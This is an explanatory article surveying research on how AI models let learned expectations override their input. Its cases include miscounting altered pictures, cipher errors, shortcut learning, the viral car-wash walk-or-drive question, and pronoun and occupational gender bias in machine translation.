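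Each question offered four options: the number in the picture, the usual number and two others. Sixteen models took the test, including two commercial ones from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. On the ordinary pictures, the models averaged 91.6% and people scored 98.9%. On the altered pictures, people scored 97.5%, while the models' average fell to 49.5%. The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, it would have made up about a third. Offering options made little difference, since the models scored 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

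The comparison slightly favors people. Their scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, and everyone had first passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they had reason to expect unusual counts. But when the models' question included a note that some images were altered and an instruction to count only what was visible, their average rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

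The differences between subjects are roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. Models were right about 82% of altered houses and gave the usual number for only 9%. For bugs, they were right 20% of the time and gave the usual number 73% of the time. Houses vary in how many chimneys they have, while an insect almost always has six legs, so the prior for insects is much stronger. But some of the gap may arise because larger numbers are harder to count. Accuracy was 69% when the correct number was two and only 20% when it was seven or more.

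Models also gave the usual number far more often when something was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when something was extra (22% to 36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. This pattern might also be reasonable, because a leg that doesn't show in an ordinary photograph is often hidden behind another, whereas an extra leg is hard to explain.

Recognising the subject of a picture seems to trigger the model's expectation. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points in CounterCount, and removing the background from Vo and colleagues' pictures raised it from 17% to 38%. It is less clear whether naming the subject has the same effect. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the CounterCount questions changed almost nothing. When Vo and colleagues added names such as "Sudoku" to their questions, accuracy fell by nearly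 five points on average for two models, with the largest drop on chess pieces and none on animals.

### Evidence that the answer doesn't use

Information about the fifth leg could be lost before the model answers, or it could remain but have too little influence on the answer. Vo and colleagues looked for this information in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. Its image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, called activations, and a language model uses them to produce an answer. The researchers generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. Without changing the model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell the two kinds apart.

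The probe was right on 95.26% of the test pictures when it used the encoder's output, and on 89.08% when it used the last layer of the language model. The model's own answers were right on only 49.71%, about the same as chance, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Most of the evidence was still present in the last layer, but it hardly affected the answer.

The probe supports a slightly weaker claim than Vo and colleagues' conclusion that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples of this one distinction, so it shows that the difference can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model had learned to treat it as a count. It may also have detected traces that the editing left in the five-legged pictures. The same model distinguished four plain rectangles from five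 only 65.52% of the time, although a probe did so 99.42% of the time. There is no usual number of rectangles, so the model must also be bad at turning what it encodes into a count.

Alzahrani and colleagues approached the question through attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each part of its input contributes to the next step. Each part $j$ gets a score $z_j$, and its share of the attention is

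$$\text{share}_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The researchers measured how much attention the parts to be counted received when the model produced its answer. In one model those parts received 35.2% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones, and in another 19.6% more. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened by adding $\log\alpha$ to each of those parts' attention scores $z_j$, which multiplies $e^{z_j}$ by $\alpha$. For example, if the legs to be counted have 10% of the attention and $\alpha$ is 3, their share rises to $0.3/(0.3+0.9)$, or 25%.

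The intervention gave the models no new information, yet it improved accuracy on the altered pictures in all 14 models whose internals were accessible, by an average of 3.3 points. This is good evidence that some errors occur because models underuse information in the picture, but the gain recovered only a small part of the 42 points lost between the ordinary and the altered pictures. The 3.3-point figure is also generous, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best. The intervention is not a practical remedy, because someone first has to mark the relevant parts of each picture.

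Training a model to locate things makes a much larger difference. Vo and colleagues tested Moondream, a small model whose counting function outputs a coordinate for each object it finds. It counted the legs correctly on 74% of the altered animals, compared with 2% for the five larger commercial models. Molmo, a larger model that can also point, was right 90% of the time when it pointed. A model that has to mark every leg can't answer just by recognising a dog. These models weren't better at everything, though. Moondream got none of the odd grid cells right and only 17% of the altered logos.

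### Probable and improbable text

Expectation can override the input in text as well. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that language models carry the effects of their training in next-word prediction into tasks that have nothing to do with probability. They made three predictions:

- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity.
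- They will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
- They will also do better when the input is probable text, but this effect will be weaker.

The main example was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding is mechanical and each coded message has exactly one solution, so how ordinary the message is shouldn't affect accuracy.

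McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why a message's probability can affect decoding even when the cipher allows only one correct answer. For a model that has mastered the cipher, the code has a likelihood of zero under every message except the right one, so the prior (how probable each message is as English text) has no effect. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives the code some likelihood under near misses. Suppose it rates the code as 50 times more likely under the correct message than under a near miss, but the near miss is 1,000 times more probable as English text. The model then favors the near miss by 20 to 1. If the correct message had been the more probable text, the same imperfect decoding would have been good enough. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's errors should look as if it calculated a likelihood and a prior separately,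 not that it does so.

To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences but only 13% of the improbable ones. Its mistakes often read better than the right answers: "Annathon" became "Annabeth", for example. Other tasks showed similar differences:

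| What varied | GPT-4's task | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into a common or rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Decoding the 13-place cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding with the 13-place cipher | 21% | 11% |

The effect also appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the familiar conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

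GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so ignorance of spelling doesn't explain the cipher results. The third prediction has the weakest support, because GPT-3.5, the other model in the study, showed no significant effect of input probability when encoding.

These scores come from versions of the two models released in June 2023 and are now out of date. The models also had to answer without writing out any working. McCoy and colleagues note that step-by-step prompts can raise accuracy substantially, and they claim only that some cases are harder than others, not that language models can't do them. Their method is still useful for predicting where errors will occur, based on what the training rewarded. The tests with altered pictures use much the same method for vision.

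### Newer models and longer reasoning

The effect has shrunk on some tasks. On Vo and colleagues' pictures, GPT-5 averaged 30.72% accuracy, compared with 20.25% for o4-mini, the best of the original five models. More than half of that gain came from chess pieces, where GPT-5 was right 85% of the time. On legs it was right only 4.76% of the time, below the older GPT-4.1's 9.52%. Grok 4, another reasoning model, averaged 17.71%, so newer models that wrote out longer reasoning didn't always do better.

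The difference between CounterCount's average of 49.5% and the 17% doesn't measure progress, because the pictures and the form of the questions are different. But CounterCount shows that the effect was still large in models from the summer of 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. Two much more modest open models did better on the altered pictures, with Gemma-4-31B reaching 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B 62.1%.

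Larger models aren't reliably better at reporting what a picture shows when it contradicts expectation. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in most of the open model families but fell in Gemma 3. In two older families that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger model gave the usual answer more often than the smaller one. A larger model may count better but also have stronger expectations, so its accuracy on these pictures could be higher or lower.

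The evidence on reasoning is more limited. Alzahrani and colleagues ran both commercial models with reasoning switched off, so their scores are not the best those models can do. Four open models, each retested once with reasoning on, gained 3.8 points on average. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. However, they didn't control the length, and the models may simply have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. On more than a third of the questions, o3 answered without any reasoning.

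## When a misleading cue decides the answer

The models that miscounted legs gave the usual number even though the picture showed a different one. Training examples can also leave open which rule a model should learn. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a model can label the pictures correctly by detecting either cows or grass. A model that learned to detect grass will get a photograph of a cow on a beach wrong, even though the photograph is unambiguous.

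### Several rules that fit the same examples

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data without being the reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from many fields. In one, a program seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned very little about pneumonia because it could identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and in effect use the rate of pneumonia there as a prior.

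Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to go by position.

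Most people would call shape the right rule, but nothing in the training pictures favours it. Training looks for a rule $f$ with a low average loss on the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

If the shape rule and the position rule give the same answer for every picture that $P$ can produce, they have the same $R_P$. An ordinary test uses fresh pictures from $P$, so it can't distinguish them either. Distinguishing them requires pictures from a different distribution, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs.

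A shortcut can work well even when the data contain exceptions. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of cows, 990 of them on grass, and 1,000 pictures of other things with no grass in them. A model that labels a picture "cow" whenever it contains grass is right about 1,990 of the 2,000 pictures, or 99.5%. Learning what a cow looks like could add at most half a percentage point, so the incentive to learn it is about as weak as the incentive to learn to count legs. Ten times as many pictures from the same source would have the same proportions, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts. Pictures of cows in other places would help more. Sometimes the model's design also helps. For example, a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture.

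Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in color, which was odd because rats see color poorly.

### Equal test scores and different behavior

Sometimes the misleading cue is the best guide in the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a program that relied on ink marks to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph doesn't contain. The most accurate rule for those photographs must therefore use the ink, and it will fail on a patient no doctor has examined yet. Every copy of the program trained on such photographs should have the same defect.

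D'Amour and colleagues argued that many failures have another cause, underspecification, which means that many different learned rules fit the training and test data equally well. Some of these rules rely on a shortcut and others don't. Because the loss doesn't distinguish between them, the rule a model learns depends on details that nobody meant to matter, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

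To test this, they trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only details of this kind. In all four areas, the resulting copies did equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently from one another on stress tests, which probe behavior that ordinary tests don't measure. A stress test can compare subgroups of cases, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one feature of an input and check whether the answer changes as it should.

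Some copies held up better than others, which shows that better rules were available without any loss of ordinary accuracy, and that training found them only by chance. If the training data had simply favoured a bad cue, all the copies should have got worse in much the same way. Developers may therefore be able to steer training towards the better rules. But a developer who trains one copy and checks only its ordinary score doesn't know which rule it has learned.

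### Cues that people can't see

A shortcut can be less visible than grass. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many of these mistakes have the same source as the network's correct answers. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and a network trained for accuracy learns to use them. A small alteration can then replace the pattern typical of dogs with one typical of cats.

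"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment with training labels that look wrong to people. The researchers altered each photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures, and it did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The visible dogs couldn't have taught it to recognise cats, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

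The main objection is that this account doesn't cover all adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the real classes. Those alterations exploited a fault in one network rather than a pattern in the world. The original experiment still shows that useful but invisible patterns exist and that networks rely on them. Removing such a shortcut can therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, unlike in the cases D'Amour and colleagues had in mind.

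### Sentence patterns as a cue

Language models can learn to use a question's grammatical pattern as a shortcut to an answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question makes no sense, but it has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first.

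To study this under control, the researchers gave further training to three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model. The 21,606 training sentences covered 17 kinds of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each kind always came in its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately bland, for instance that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another, so only the pattern showed which kind of fact it was. The test then asked for facts in their usual pattern or in one borrowed from another kind. These are the results for the largest version, with 13 billion parameters, after instruction training:

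| Wording of the test sentence | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with opposite meanings | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Using a borrowed grammatical pattern more than halved accuracy, although the correct answer stayed the same. Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed accuracy if the pattern was the usual one. A model that had memorised that Paris goes with France would also ignore opposites, but it shouldn't lose half its accuracy when the grammar changes. The smallest version, with one billion parameters, fell from 93% to 42% on the original wording, and a larger size didn't protect against the shortcut. Random words usually did lead to wrong answers, however, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is more extreme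 than the typical result.

The researchers built the link between grammar and topic into the training data, so these results show that models can learn such a shortcut, but not how often they learn it from ordinary text. Their tests of models without this extra training gave mixed results. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 85% to 48% with synonyms in a borrowed pattern. In the same comparison on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the score of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81%.

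### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk. He needed to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News. Some commenters connected it to the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how a program can work out which unstated facts matter.

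A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, so it is a useful cue for most questions of this form. Here, an unstated requirement of the goal overrides that cue.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, ran an informal test in which 53 models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 11 models were right on a single run. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were. Those 33 consistently preferred the wrong answer, since a model guessing at random would get all ten wrong only about once in a thousand tries.

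A model's answer in the single run was a poor predictor of its later answers. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" the first time, arguing that walking burns calories, which people replace with food that takes energy to produce. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still recommended walking.

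Another company, Rapidata, put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better. Nobody knows how carefully these people read the question, so the figure is better evidence of how people answer quickly than of what they can work out. Opper has a commercial interest in the subject, since its article recommends a type of product that it sells. Ten runs per model also give only a rough estimate of each model's accuracy.

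### How distance shifts the answer

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the preference more precisely in seven open models. They used three errands: getting a car washed 100 m away, filling its tank 50 m away, and replacing a flat tire 80 m away. Each errand had six phrasings, for a total of 18 prompts per model, and driving was always the correct answer. Six of the seven models chose walking for every phrasing of the car-wash question. Across all three errands, these six answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly.

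The researchers didn't let the models write anything. They added the word "Final:" after the prompt and read off the probability that the model gave to each answer as the next word. Their score is the log-odds of walking:

$$s=\log P(\text{walk})-\log P(\text{drive})$$

A score of zero means that the model gives both answers equal probability, and a positive score means that it favours walking. The six models that failed the car-wash question had average scores from 2.2 to 13.8, which correspond to odds in favour of walking of about 9 to 1 and nearly a million to 1.

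The researchers then changed the distance in 14 steps from 10 m to 100 km. They did this for the car wash and also for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treats the need for the car as decisive, its car-wash score should stay below zero at every distance, and the curve should be flat. If the need is just one more consideration, the car-wash curve should look like the coffee-shop curve moved down by some amount $\delta$:

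$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

All seven models fitted the second description. These are their scores at 10 m, with the shortest distance tested at which each model preferred driving:

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
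| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Subtracting from log-odds is the same as dividing the odds, so the hidden requirement acts like evidence in Bayes' rule. For Qwen3.5-27B, the odds of walking 10 m for coffee are about 450 to 1. The need for the car divides them by about 40, which leaves 11 to 1 in favour of walking. A requirement that makes walking useless should instead bring the odds close to zero, wherever they start.

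GPT-OSS-120B answered the car-wash question correctly without handling the need for the car very differently from other models. It had only a weak preference for walking, about 2.5 to 1 even for coffee 10 m away, so a moderate shift toward driving was enough to change its answer. The shift was smaller for the tire errand, and at 10 m this model also preferred walking. A correct answer to the car-wash question therefore doesn't show that a model has taken the car into account.

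Li and colleagues support their reading with the correlation between the two curves, which was at least 0.80 for every model and errand. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The points where the curves cross zero are more convincing. Six models favor walking to the car wash from 100 m away but driving from 3 km away, although the car is needed in both cases.

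The method also prevented models that normally reason before answering from doing so. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, the right answer, in this study, but it was right in only one of ten runs of Opper's test, which asked for a reason. The two tests also differed in wording and distance, so it is unclear why the results disagree.

Distance doesn't always decide the answer. When the researchers varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, four of six models made the right choice at every distance. When they varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six were right at every price.

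### Whether the question is unfair

One objection is that the question doesn't say where the car is, and walking would be right if it were already at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that some people blamed whoever wrote the question for giving too little information. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, GPT-5.4 chose driving but included the same exception in its answer.

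The objection is correct about the wording, but it doesn't explain the models' answers very well. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the car is already at the car wash. Walking can then be right at most 10% of the time, so the best answer is still to drive. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of walking would require a 90% chance that the car was there. Also, the reasons models gave in Opper's test were about short distances, fuel and the environment. One partial exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

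To check their later questions, Li and colleagues also showed human raters 141 candidate scenarios, each in a version where a hidden requirement applies and a version where it doesn't. They kept 100 for which at least four of five raters agreed on the best choice in each version. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Because the raters agreed, vague wording is unlikely to explain errors on these questions.

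### Questions with and without the requirement

Asking both versions also reveals models that are right for the wrong reason. A model that always recommends driving would answer the car-wash question correctly, but it would also recommend driving 50 meters to buy a gift card at the car wash, when walking would do. As with the stars and moons, only a case where the two rules give different answers can distinguish them.

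Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses the same option when the requirement has gone. Li and colleagues call the difference selectivity:

$$S=p_A-p_R$$

A model that responds only to the requirement scores 1. One that always drives scores 0, even though its $p_A$ is perfect. In July 2026 the researchers put each question to ten models seven times, offering the two options as A and B. The last column covers the 16 scenarios of the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination:

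| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ | $p_A$, car-wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | |

All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never preferred the wrong option when a requirement applied, but it still acted on the requirement in 18% of its answers after the researchers removed it. It ranks first by $p_A$ alone but fourth by selectivity. The human score is a little inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

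The models missed real requirements most often in scenarios of the car-wash type. Across all ten models, $p_A$ was 73% on these scenarios and at least 92% on every other type, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service or a step that has to come first. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

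Stating the requirement helped the models that had missed it most often. Adding a clause that stated it raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. These models could use the requirement when it was stated, and much of their difficulty was in inferring it themselves.

Models also made more errors when the cue was stronger. A separate set of 500 prompts, given to 14 models, included 19 scenarios with strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue. Accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one. In this set, the versions with and without the requirement also differed in other ways, so the results are better evidence of how widespread the errors are than of what causes them.

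The original question has become a poor test of newer models. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, told IBM's magazine that it no longer works because "It's been learned" from discussions online. That may be true of some models, but the evidence is thin. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, GPT-5.2 chose "drive" after failing all ten runs of the earlier test, but a single vote in a different format doesn't show that anything has changed. Results also depend on the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with a prompt that made it reason first, but only 0% to 30% of the time when the same instructions were part of a long commercial prompt. The new scenarios are better evidence, because a model can't have memorised their answers from the viral post. In those scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had stopped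 making the car-wash mistake by July 2026, and GPT-5.4 still made it about half the time.

### Numbers that invite a calculation

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. The requests included numbers that made them look like planning problems. To pass, a model had to point out that the plan couldn't work rather than produce one anyway. Another language model judged the responses.

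Claude Opus 4.7 did best among 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed less than 30%. Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests so that a strong model would fail them, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Models also passed less often when a request contained more numbers. This fits the idea that numbers prompt models to calculate, although requests with more numbers may also be harder in other ways.

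GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but went ahead with the plan anyway in 44.0% of its responses. It pointed out the problem and refused in only 27.1%. Much as in the distance sweep, the requirement registered but didn't decide the response.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but that the task suppresses it. They took responses in which four models had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway, then asked those models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. However, the models had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so we would expect them to know about it. The result is weaker evidence about responses that never mentioned the problem, which were common in several models.

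A model may also notice a requirement more easily when it is given two options than when it is given an open request. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in every car-wash-type scenario, where "drive" was one of the options. It passed only 27.2% of the time on Wu and colleagues' requests with a missing prerequisite, where it had to object without prompting.

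## Ambiguous questions and the choice of one reading

Walking to the car wash was right only on an unlikely reading of the question, in which the car was already there. Many other questions have two or more likely readings, and the right answer depends on which one the user meant. A sentence can be ambiguous in several ways:

- A word can have more than one meaning. "Where is the bank?" could be about money or a river.
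- The grammar can allow more than one structure. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers.
- A word can refer to more than one thing. In "Anna told Maria that she had won", the winner could be either woman.
- The context can be missing. "Who was the president?" has a different answer for different years.

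As with *tu* and *vous*, more training data wouldn't show which one this user has in mind.

### How the first words settle the reading

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and nothing forces it to choose a reading before it starts. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Suppose a model's training makes the older film the more probable reading, at 60%. The ideal probability of the next word $w$ is then an average over the readings $r$ of the question $x$:

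$$P(w\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(w\mid x,r)$$

An answer might open with "The snake was voiced by", which fits both films and so leaves the 1967 reading at 60% and the 2016 reading at 40%. The next word is then "Sterling" with a probability of about 60% or "Scarlett" with about 40%, and software that picks the most probable word writes "Sterling". The model now continues from text that includes "Sterling", which is almost impossible on the 2016 reading, so by Bayes' rule the 1967 reading rises from 60% to nearly 100%. "Holloway" follows, and any later director or date will probably belong to the 1967 film too, because few texts switch films partway through an answer. The finished answer doesn't show that the 2016 reading had a 40% chance.

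A single character can determine which reading a query expresses. In SQL, a language for querying databases, the film request becomes `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20` if the budget applies to both genres. Without the brackets, the budget applies only to thrillers, because SQL evaluates AND before OR. A model that writes the condition in this order has chosen a reading by the time it writes or omits the first bracket, before it gets to the budget.

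Drawing words at random, which should sometimes bring up another reading, added few readings of ambiguous database requests when Saparina and Lapata tested it with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A single answer covered 21.2% of a request's valid readings on average, and ten answers together covered 24.2%. No set of ten covered every reading. Ten answers did somewhat better on questions about a passage of text, covering every reading 18.7% of the time, up from 10.6% for one answer. The model never asked what the user meant or mentioned that the request was ambiguous.

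They conclude that the model's probabilities don't capture the ambiguity. But only about half of its database queries were correct on any reading, which also limits coverage, and the sampling settings may have hidden some alternatives. The temperature was 0.7, and the software sampled only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 80%. If the software applies the temperature first, a 75/25 split between two tokens becomes 83/17, and the second token is excluded because the first alone exceeds 80%.

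### "He" or "she" in translation

Turkish and Finnish each have one pronoun for "he" and "she" (*o* and *hän*). As *Translate With Care* (2025) points out, translating into English may therefore require choosing a gender that the source doesn't specify.

Suppose the original means "the doctor arrived and [he or she] sat down", and 70% of the matching sentences in the training data have "he". A well-trained model gives "he" a probability of 70%, and software that always picks the likelier word writes "he" every time. As with the smudged digits, all the errors fall on the less common case, here the women. The share of "he" rises from 70% in the data to 100% in the output, which researchers call amplification. Drawing the pronoun at random with the model's probabilities would keep the proportions at 70/30, but only 58% of the pronouns would be right, rather than 70%. The 70% is also the share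 of "he" in the texts, which may differ from the share of men among doctors.

Some translation programs choose the same reading 100% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) tested OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models, on a sentence that left a mechanic's gender open. All the models produced only masculine nouns, whatever the target language. Versions adjusted to reduce the bias still did so in Spanish, French and Russian, but in Ukrainian all their outputs included a feminine form. Abrupt changes like this would be expected if the models pick the likelier word, because a shift in probability doesn't affect the output until the probability crosses one half.

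Translation systems built on language models can be less extreme. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama2 and TowerBase used the masculine about 85% of the time when the source gave no clue to gender. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained further to follow instructions, used it about 75% of the time.

A larger test starts from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) used 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, to translate 1,827 Basque sentences about people's jobs into Spanish and French, which usually mark gender on the names of jobs. They compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country. Every system favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers there, but roughly 85% of the Spanish translations for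 this job were masculine, about 24 times the share the employment figures would suggest. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine forms.

The systems' choices of gender partly reflected real employment. For GPT-5, the correlation between the share of feminine forms in Spanish and the share of women in each job was 0.49, the highest of the 15 systems. But employment figures aren't training data, so the comparison can't show whether a system copied the imbalance it learned or exaggerated it. A masculine noun also doesn't always imply that the person is a man, because Spanish and French use the masculine as a general form.

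*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of OLMo 7B with its training data, which the model's developers had published. In a sample of that data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's texts about these occupations under-represented women slightly more than the data did. This amplification is much smaller than a jump from 70% to 100%, which makes sense because the software drew words at random. But lowering the temperature to 0.7, which should turn a 70/30 split into 77/23, had little effect on the base model, so the arithmetic for one pronoun doesn't fully predict what happens over a whole text.

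Later training can also push a model's guesses the other way, toward women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about people in 15 jobs, without stating their gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. For example, if 30% of the base model's characters were women, the share after the third stage would be 57%. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the models wrote about women more often than US employment figures would suggest.

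The data for the first stage don't explain this. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 jobs were male. Some of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction. Differences between jobs remained large throughout. For example, carpenters were rarely women, while secretaries usually were. Post-training changed the overall share of women much more than it changed which jobs the models associated with women.

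### How often assistants ask

AmbigQA, released in 2020 by Sewon Min and colleagues, was an early large test of ambiguous questions. It takes questions from an existing collection and pairs each ambiguous one with several specific rewrites, each with its own answer. A system has to find all the plausible answers. Su and Cardie (2026) report in *Knowing but Not Showing* that more than half of the original questions had more than one plausible answer. AmbiEnt, released in 2023 by Alisa Liu and colleagues, uses pairs of sentences to test whether models recognise that one sentence may or may not follow from the other, depending on how the reader interprets an ambiguous phrase. Su and Cardie cite it as evidence that language models often do worse when there are several interpretations.

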